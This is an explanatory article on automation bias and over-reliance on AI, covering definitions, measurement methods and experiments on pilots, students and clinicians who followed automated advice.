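# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI: how they differ and why the difference matters to users

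## What do "automation bias" and "over-reliance" mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking, even though contrary evidence is available. The cue can be a warning light in a cockpit or a paragraph from a chatbot. Over-reliance on AI means relying on an AI system more than the situation warrants. People over-rely when they accept wrong output, or when they hand over work they had good reason to do themselves, even if the AI does it well. Much of the vocabulary comes from researchers who studied pilots and plant operators in the 1980s and 1990s. AI researchers later adopted it, and some of the words changed meaning.

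A hypothetical example shows both problems. A manager asks an AI assistant to draft a letter telling a supplier when a contract ends. The draft gives the date as 30 June, although the contract, open on her other screen, gives 31 May. She finds the draft well written and sends it. Later, she asks the assistant to write a colleague's yearly performance review from his project records. Every statement in the review is accurate, but she signs it without having thought about his work at all.

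The problem with the letter is easy to diagnose because the date was wrong and she could have checked it. The review contains no error, but the colleague presumably believes that his manager has considered his year and formed a view of it, which she hasn't. If he asks why he got praise for his planning and no mention of his work with clients, she can't give a reason beyond what the review says.

### Bainbridge and the leftover jobs

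The worry predates most of the terms for it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from flight decks. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the human operator. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators are usually left to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not.

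Bainbridge thought it nearly impossible for a person to monitor an automated plant. People cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so they need an alarm to alert them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that a plant may use a computer to make decisions because it is faster than a person and can use more information. The operator cannot check such decisions as they happen, and can at best judge whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgement that was already found inadequate for the job.

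Taking over raises a separate problem, which does not depend on the machine making mistakes. Manual skills and knowledge fade when they aren't used. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when an emergency comes, and emergencies call for more skill than ordinary running does. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

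In her paper, she also uses the word "deskilled" to describe a job that has been reduced to monitoring. In writing on AI, "deskilling" usually means that a person loses an ability, or fails to develop it, because a machine does the work.

### Automation bias, its two errors and complacency

The term "automation bias" came out of aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), and in a 1998 study of airline cockpits, they still described it as a recently documented factor. In their definition, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb. For example, a pilot who would otherwise compare several instruments accepts the computer's message without checking them.

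The definition of automation bias varies slightly. In the 1998 abstract, the term refers to the errors themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring software by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, quotes a version from the same research group as the abstract, in which automation bias is the tendency that leads to errors. The second version seems more useful, because someone can be in the habit of not checking for months before the machine makes its first mistake.

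The errors come in two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as the manager did with her letter. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose her assistant also warned of dates that conflict with documents on file. If she typed the wrong date herself and assumed it was correct because no warning appeared, that would be an omission error. In both cases she could have checked the date in the contract on her other screen, and this matters to the definition. If she had no way to look it up, she would have been misinformed, which is a different problem.

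Aviation researchers already had a related term, complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, who developed a questionnaire to measure people's inclination towards it in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), found that definitions vary but share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. Researchers disagree about the last element. Some infer complacency only after an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because it builds the supposed effect into the cause. The alternative is to define complacency as monitoring a system less than the situation requires, measured by comparing how often a person looks with how often they should. By that definition, an operator may be complacent for years without an error occurring. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency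 and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treat complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The term "over-reliance" long predates chatbots. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used it to define "misuse", one of their four terms for how people interact with automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Two of the other terms are "use", the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, and "disuse", the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly because of too many false alarms.

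Unlike the other terms, "abuse" describes the actions of designers and managers rather than operators. Designers automate a function, and managers introduce the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the technology, which is roughly Bainbridge's complaint. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. So even in 1997, a user's over-reliance could be described in these terms as a response to someone else's bad decision.

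*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. AI researchers mostly call disuse under-reliance, meaning that a person rejects or ignores correct AI advice. They have good reason to avoid the older terms, since "misuse" in discussions of AI now tends to mean deliberate harm, such as fraud or hacking.

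### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. They connect the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

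Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may have no time to engage an automatic system, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Conversely, the manager may doubt her assistant's accuracy but send the letter anyway because it is late and she wants to go home. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to learn how much they rely on it, and watching whether they follow its advice does not show how much they trust it.

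Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what a system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They use "specificity" to describe whether the person trusts particular functions or the system as a whole. A manager who trusted her assistant's prose but doubted its dates would have fairly specific trust, and in this case would have sent a correct letter.

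The corresponding standard for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both parts are necessary because someone could easily meet the first by accepting all advice, or the second by rejecting all of it.

Two further terms describe common and often sensible behaviour, and neither implies a fault. Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task takes. Epistemic deference is treating another's judgement as more authoritative than one's own because of who or what it comes from, as most patients do with a surgeon.

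### How "over-reliance" came into AI research

In *Overreliance on AI* (2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu defined over-reliance narrowly, as occurring when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. They were concerned about oversight, because policymakers want humans to supervise AI systems, and users who accept wrong answers fail to catch the errors they are the last to check for. In a follow-up, *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024), Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu classed both over-reliance and under-reliance as inappropriate reliance.

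*AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which describes IBM's catalogue of AI risks, defines over-reliance similarly but more loosely, as putting too much trust in a model and accepting output that is likely incorrect. This again combines the attitude with the act. By either definition, the manager over-relied on her assistant for the letter but not for the performance review, because nothing in the review was incorrect.

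*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance more broadly, as either adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to a system when that is undesirable. The paper emphasizes that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling or an attitude, and describes it as typically unintentional.

They credit the two-part definition to Kim, Watkins and colleagues, whose *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) is an interview study with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. The credit looks like a mistake, because Kim and colleagues do not define over-reliance or use the word. They write about trust, and distinguish two acts that can follow from it. One is accepting a particular output, such as the app's name for the bird in a photograph. The other is choosing to use the AI for a task at all,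 such as consulting the app about a sick bird whose treatment depends on its species. The two-part definition could have grown out of this distinction, and Kim is also a co-author of the 2025 paper. But Ibrahim and colleagues call the definition a common one, so it may well have an earlier source.

Other papers have used the definition anyway. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, gives it as the typical definition of over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses it, this time crediting Ibrahim and colleagues. Both papers give the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate their definition with a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing security holes. These examples all involve accepting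 wrong output, and none illustrates the second half of the definition, which is delegating something that the person should have kept.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain what makes a delegation undesirable. Elsewhere they describe over-reliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities. By that description, the manager did nothing wrong in delegating the review, since the assistant was capable of writing it. But "undesirable" can also cover handing AI a task that the person had good reason to do or decide personally, whether or not the output is right. The review is such a case if a manager has good reason to judge her own staff.

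For open-ended uses such as career advice, where there is no correct answer to check against, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the outcome one wanted. By this test, the review succeeded if the company wanted an accurate page for its files, but not if it wanted a manager who knows how her staff are doing.

Some recent uses of "over-reliance" are even broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, has a category called "overreliance and unsafe use" that includes emotional dependence on AI, inappropriate relationships with it, harm from using it in emergencies, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties. Used this broadly, the term covers both single mistakes and years-long habits.

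Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance from overdependence. Over-reliance is a failure of judgement in a particular instance, while overdependence is a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes AI for her own judgement and learning. A manager who sends out one AI-written performance review without reading it is over-relying. If she has had the assistant write every review for three years and no longer forms a view of her staff without it, she is overdependent. The two can reinforce each other, and either can contribute to deskilling, but each can also arise alone. Someone who isn't overdependent can still send one wrong date that an assistant gave her. Someone else can become overdependent by handing over a thousand small tasks, each for a good reason, until she can no longer do them herself.

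## How do the two differ, and can one happen without the other?

Some writers on AI use "automation bias" and "over-reliance" as near synonyms, others treat automation bias as one cause of over-reliance, and at least one glossary classifies over-reliance as a form of automation bias. The second view is the most useful, because each can occur without the other, and an organisation that looks for only one will miss cases of the other.

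### Three ways of relating the terms

Policy writers often treat the terms as near synonyms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. They mention contrary evidence only for "severe instances", in which users favour the system's recommendation despite it. They also include inappropriate delegation, which means giving a system more responsibility than its designers intended. They cite the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The car could not do the job that the driver had left to it. Their definition does not obviously cover delegating a task that the system can do perfectly well, such as having an assistant write a performance review.

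The European Union's AI Act also merges the terms. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and as far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

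The two ideas are easy to confuse. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, defines automation bias in a single sentence as both a tendency to over-rely and, in Mosier and Skitka's older wording, a "heuristic replacement" for seeking information. The older wording describes how someone reaches a decision, while to say that someone over-relies is to judge that they relied too much.

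Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish automation bias from over-reliance. They list automation bias, complacency and cognitive offloading among the mental mechanisms researchers use to explain over-reliance. Other explanations lie outside the user's mind, such as an employer who treats the AI system as an authority. Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise describe automation bias as a possible trigger of over-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

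Few sources seem to treat over-reliance as a type of automation bias, but the online glossary of the book *Artificial Intelligence for Human Computer Interaction* defines it as "a form of automation bias" in which people follow AI guidance without examining it enough to assess its value. By this definition, a person who examines the guidance thoroughly cannot be over-relying on it, whatever tasks she has handed to the AI.

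If the two terms are synonyms, or if one includes the other, their definitions already determine whether one can happen without the other. If one causes the other, the question stays open, because a cause doesn't always produce its usual effect and the effect can have other causes.

### How each can occur alone

Whether the manager over-relied on the AI assistant depends on whether its output was right and whether she should have delegated the task.

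| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She was right to delegate the task | The assistant correctly converts a supplier's prices from dollars to euros. There is no over-reliance. | The letter gives the wrong end date for the contract, and she sends it. She has accepted wrong output. |
| She should have done the task herself | The performance review is accurate, but she has not thought about her colleague's work. This is undesirable delegation. | The review credits him with a project that someone else ran, and she signs it. She has done both. |

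The table has no separate cell for automation bias because it records what happened, not how the user came to accept the output. If she never checks the currency conversions and they are always correct, she may have automation bias without having over-relied on anything.

Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias. Suppose the manager thinks carefully about whether to let the assistant write her staff reviews, and decides to because it will save her two days a year. She then checks every sentence against the project records and corrects the errors, so she isn't following the machine in place of checking. But if she had good reason to judge her staff herself, she has still delegated too much, because checking that a judgement fits the records is not the same as making one.

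Ibrahim and colleagues' two-part definition of over-reliance covers what the manager did, but they also say that over-reliance is typically unintentional and produces measurable failures in judgement or oversight. Her decision, however, was deliberate, and her oversight of the text was excellent.

People can also accept wrong output without any bias. Suppose a later amendment moved the contract's end date to 31 May, but nobody filed it, so the manager's copy still shows 30 June. The assistant's draft letter also gives 30 June. The manager checks the draft against her copy, finds that the dates match and sends the letter. The date is wrong, but she did what a careful person would do with the documents she had.

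Kahn and colleagues describe the UK Post Office scandal as a notable case of automation bias, although the system involved was not AI. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Users of the system accepted its output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and in effect preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Somebody also accepted wrong output in the case of the missing amendment, but there was no contrary evidence to ignore.

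### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Counts of automation bias and over-reliance can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A user accepts all 1,000 outputs from an AI system, and 950 are right. In 30 of the 50 wrong cases, her own file contains evidence against the output. Separately, 100 of the 1,000 are decisions she should have made herself.

Automation bias shows as error in 30 cases. She accepted wrong output in 50, which are those 30 and another 20 in which she had nothing to check against. Undesirable delegation occurred in 100. If errors were as common among those 100 as among the rest, about 95 of them came with accurate output. (The true number could be anywhere from 50 to 100, depending on how many of the errors fell among the decisions she should have kept.)

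She therefore over-relied in about 145 cases, counting the 50 wrong outputs and the 95 accurate ones that she should not have asked for. An auditor who looked only for errors would miss nearly two-thirds of these cases. If she had compared every output with her file, she could have caught 30 of the errors but not the other 20, and she would still have delegated all 100 decisions.

### How researchers measure reliance

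Most experiments sort people's decisions by whether the AI was right. The over-reliance rate is usually the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is usually the share of right outputs that they reject. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Some studies also report how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right.

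The simple rates have a weakness. When someone's final answer matches the AI's, she may have followed the AI or may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They discard the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

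- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong at first, got right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases in which she was wrong at first and got right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right at first, got wrong advice and kept her answer ÷ all cases in which she was right at first and got wrong advice.

Both run from 0 to 1, and someone with perfect discrimination would score 1 on each. Suppose the user with the 1,000 outputs had first answered every question alone. She was wrong in 200 of the cases where the AI was right. Of the 50 cases where the AI was wrong, she was right in the 30 covered by her file and made the same mistake as the AI in the other 20. She then accepted every AI output, so her RAIR is 200 ÷ 200 = 1 and her RSR is 0 ÷ 30 = 0. The RSR excludes the 20 shared mistakes because she had no correct answer to give up in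 those cases. The simple over-reliance rate includes them, so it would be 50 out of 50.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection to the standard definition of over-reliance. Studies often find that people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet researchers who apply the standard definition to the same results find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed it too much.

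A person's over-reliance, as usually measured by how many wrong AI answers she accepts, can fall while her decisions get worse. Suppose she and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 80 of them, and nothing in the questions helps her tell which 80. If she always follows the AI, she gets 80 right and accepts 20 wrong answers. If she follows it on a random 80 questions and trusts herself on the other 20, she accepts only 16 wrong answers on average, but she gets just 68 right (64 from the AI and 4 of her own).

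Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational person with the same information would. They measure two losses separately: the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They say that if an AI's errors have no detectable pattern, a person seeking the best performance should always follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is better on average.

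In the 1,000-output example, a rational user would have used her file to reject the 30 outputs it contradicted, and might well have accepted the other 20. So Guo and colleagues' approach comes closer to measuring automation bias than the plain count of 50 does. But it scores decisions by their results, regardless of who should have made them.

### A 2026 study that uses the word loosely

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and an AI model together could outperform either alone in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. In one condition, they showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. They used questions on which the model's confidence was low, and analysed 122 of them.

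On the 46 questions that the model answered correctly, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% without help to 60.9% with it. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues conclude that this asymmetry indicates over-reliance.

The asymmetry is weak evidence for that. On the questions the model got wrong, people were on average no less accurate with its suggestions than without help. Even people who weighed the advice carefully would show the same pattern if the advice was good, because only a right suggestion contains the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that the asymmetry was absent when they broke each question into smaller parts and asked people to help with the uncertain ones. But that method did not help on the questions the model got right either. Accuracy on those was 35.8%, compared with 43.5% for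 people working alone, though again the difference could be due to chance.

The same paper has evidence that fits the ordinary definition of over-reliance much more closely. When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. But those who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, presumably because some of them chose the model's second answer, which could be correct when its first was not. If so, people adopted a wrong suggestion in a little under half of these cases. Xu and colleagues also found 15 questions that most unaided people answered correctly but most people shown two wrong suggestions did not. Such a result would show over-reliance, although with about three answers per question, some of the reversals may be luck.

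None of these figures isolates automation bias. Participants could search the internet, so they could probably have found contrary evidence for some questions, but accuracy and adoption rates can't show who looked for it.

### What happens as AI gets more accurate

Every measure described so far depends on the AI making mistakes, and a user can't accept more wrong outputs than the system produces. For 1,000 outputs, that limit is 50 at 95% accuracy, 10 at 99%, 1 at 99.9% and zero at 100%. The number of decisions that the user should have made herself stays at 100, however accurate the system is.

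Ratios do not solve this problem. RSR is calculated from cases in which the AI was wrong, so at 99.9% accuracy it would rest on one case at most, and at 100% it would require dividing by zero. RAIR can still be calculated, but someone who accepts everything gets a perfect score. By Guo and colleagues' definition, over-reliance on a flawless system is impossible, because a rational person seeking the best result would always follow it. Schemmer and colleagues also propose an overall test, in which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which is impossible if the AI is flawless.

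In a laboratory, researchers can make errors more frequent by choosing the questions. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a program that was 86% accurate, but they selected the 16 reviews each person saw so that the program was wrong on half of them. This is a sensible way to study how people respond to errors, but an employer whose staff use a system that is 99.9% accurate would have to wait for about 1,000 outputs to see an error.

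An overall reliance score can also hide how people respond when the AI is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%). If most of the advice is right, people can raise their overall score just by following more of it.

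Measures based on error also require somebody to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a software company calls its system fair if it selects women for interview at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the company's own standard, but the employer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. Whether a recruiter who approves the list has accepted wrong output therefore depends on whose standard applies. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Most earlier research on reliance has looked at accuracy, explanations and how trustworthy the AI seems.

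Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a measure that works even if the AI never errs. They would periodically test people with the AI switched off and divide the change in performance by the time between tests. A negative result means people are getting worse at doing the task on their own. So far they have tried this only in a computer simulation. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance rarely measure loss of skill.

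Di Santi and Florida also propose a less convincing measure, the "dependency ratio", which divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and the AI together. An expert who works out every answer herself and agrees with a flawless AI would score 1, the same as someone who copies its answers without reading them.

Tests with the AI switched off can detect lost skill, but they would not identify the 100 decisions that the user should have made herself, because she might be as capable of making them as ever. To find them, someone would have to review each decision she delegated and judge whether she had good reason to make it herself.

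## What did experiments on pilots and clinicians find before chatbots?

From the early 1990s to 2023, researchers repeatedly found pilots, students and doctors following automated advice that contradicted other information in front of them. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the automation's mistakes, so they could count who acted on wrong advice (a commission error) and who missed a problem because no alert appeared (an omission error). The best-known early result came from a study with very few participants. Some of the better-controlled experiments that followed found that an imperfect aid can cause new errors and still improve performance overall.

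### A damaged engine in the simulator

In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two computerised cockpit checklists with the usual paper one at NASA's Ames Research Center. With the first, pilots touched a screen to acknowledge each item. The second sensed most of the aircraft's settings and marked completed items automatically, so pilots had to deal only with the rest. Twelve two-person crews from a major airline flew a four-leg trip in a simulator, four crews with each checklist.

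Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, looked at what the crews did on the last leg. Just after take-off, an engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. No other instrument showed a fire, but both engines had lost power, the right one much more than the left. Shutting down the left engine was therefore a mistake, because it left the crew with the weaker engine. According to the usual figures, given in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with automatic ones.

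Those percentages represent one crew out of four and three crews out of four. If the checklist had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, about half the time. Two of the four crews with the touch-screen version made the same mistake.

All twelve crews got the same fire warning, so any real difference between them came from how they worked through the problem. The crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft, which suggests that the automatic checklist may have discouraged this. But an experienced pilot observing from the cockpit rated the automatic-checklist crews highest for communication and decision-making. Those crews also finished the routine checklists fastest.

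### Airline pilots and a false fire alarm

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system reported an engine fire that did not exist. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would help them recognise a real fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine based on the message alone.

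On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but did not follow it. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator never displayed, so pilots' own accounts of having checked are poor evidence that they did.

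This is stronger evidence than the 1992 result, because nearly every pilot made the error and the pilots themselves agreed it was one. But no group flew without the automated alerts, so the study cannot show how many of these pilots would have shut down an engine after a false alarm from an old-fashioned fire bell.

### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made the missing comparison between people with and without a computerised aid, using students. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what is evidently the same experiment, gives the details. Half of the 80 undergraduates had the aid. All of them used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and indicated which button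 to press.

The experiment included 100 events, spread over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the aid's users that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were never wrong. The average scores below are calculated from Skitka's figures.

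| | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (they saw no false instruction) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the clearest evidence of omission errors in this early work. Both groups had the same gauges and map for the same six events, but the aided group missed 41% of the events while the unaided group missed 3%. (In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but her averages work out to 59%.) Commission errors were even more common. Only one aided participant made none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six false instructions.

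These students made errors by following the aid even though they thought it was sometimes wrong. On average, they estimated that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

In the 1999 paper, people with the aid got five more of the 100 events right than people without it. According to the abstract, people without the aid outperformed people with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On these scores, aided people averaged about an eighth of a correct answer more per event when the aid worked, and about half of one fewer when it failed. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, and it would have stopped being useful if it had failed on roughly 20.

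That calculation assumes people would behave the same way at any failure rate and that every event matters equally. In a real cockpit, one unnoticed engine failure could outweigh any number of prompt radio calls.

Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as a co-pilot who helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions.

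### Watching a system that rarely changes

In the experiments on automation bias, an aid gave people instructions or failed to alert them. Research on complacency used a slightly different task, in which the automation did a job and a person watched for its failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand in four 30-minute sessions. Meanwhile, an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one.

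In one experiment, participants watched gauges while doing other tasks, with an automated routine to catch faults. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the faults. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the changing one, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures with either routine.

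Merritt and colleagues describe later studies in the background to their complacency questionnaire. People detect more failures when a system is less reliable, but even then they detect fewer than when they perform the whole task by hand. Researchers who tracked eye movements found that operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process, so complacency can be observed directly, before any accident.

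Experiments with doctors show that people can miss errors in automated advice even when they have only one task. The second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues had seemed to suggest that giving people less to do would solve the problem, because participants with only one task caught almost every automation failure.

### Prescriptions and mammograms

Some clinical decision support systems suggest a diagnosis or a drug, and others only warn of a possible problem. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from health care and other fields. They pooled the few clinical experiments that allowed it and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This increase is relative, so if doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. The effect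 is far smaller than the cockpit results would suggest.

The same three researchers then ran an experiment with 26 general practitioners, which they published in 2014. Each doctor prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw a computer's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in six of the 20 cases. Because the doctors answered first, the researchers could see who abandoned a right answer. The ratios that Schemmer and colleagues later proposed use the same before-and-after comparison. Doctors switched from right to wrong in 5.2% of cases and from wrong to right in 13.1%. Despite the wrong advice, the share of correct prescriptions rose from about 50% to 58%.

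*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) used a larger group and found larger effects. The study asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients. In some cases the software correctly warned of a prescribing error, in others it gave wrong advice (missing an error or warning of one that didn't exist), and in others it gave no advice. The students could look up the drugs in a reference source.

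In the simplest cases, correct warnings cut the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38 percentage points compared with no advice. When the software was running but failed to warn them, that share rose by 33 points. When it gave a false warning, 66% of the students acted on it. In the most complex cases, the corresponding figures were 39 points, 27 points and 52%. The students' only task was to write a safe prescription, with no gauges to watch or aircraft to steer.

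The clearest results for specialists come from breast screening. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and chose many films on which it had failed. Readers using the software recognised 21% of the cancer cases it had left unmarked, compared with 46% for readers without it. Readers apparently took an unmarked area as evidence that nothing was there, though the software was only meant to draw attention to places worth a second look.

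Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested more definite advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms on the standard breast imaging scale, which runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious. Beside each mammogram, the researchers showed a category they had chosen themselves, but they told the radiologists it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

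| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. With wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but still got more than half the cases wrong. Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with none, so their figures don't show how accurate the same radiologists would have been without suggestions.

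### Disagreements over experience, workload and time pressure

Experts make these errors too. The false fire alarm misled professional pilots, and the wrong categories misled radiologists with years of practice. Researchers disagree on whether experience helps. It helped in the mammogram study, and the less experienced general practitioners were quicker to switch to the computer's answer. But Mosier and her colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

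These findings may be compatible. Radiologists gain experience largely by reading films, so they can compare a suggestion with their own judgement. Airline pilots' experience also includes thousands of hours with automation that worked. No experiment before 2024 seems to have separated skill at the task from familiarity with the machine, and a sample of five very experienced radiologists is too small to settle the question.

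The evidence on workload conflicts more directly. Goddard and colleagues listed workload, task complexity and time constraints among the factors that influence automation bias, and Parasuraman and colleagues had found that doing other tasks at the same time had a very large effect. But when Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of the prescriptions and interrupted some of the students, neither change made a significant difference. In the 2014 study of general practitioners, task difficulty did influence how often doctors changed their answers.

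The kind of task probably explains much of the difference between Parasuraman's result and Lyell's. People watching a gauge for failures neglect it when something else needs their attention, but do well otherwise. A doctor who receives a recommendation is already attending to the case, so wrong advice can mislead her even when she has nothing else to do. This suggests that we need further evidence before applying findings about monitoring to advice.

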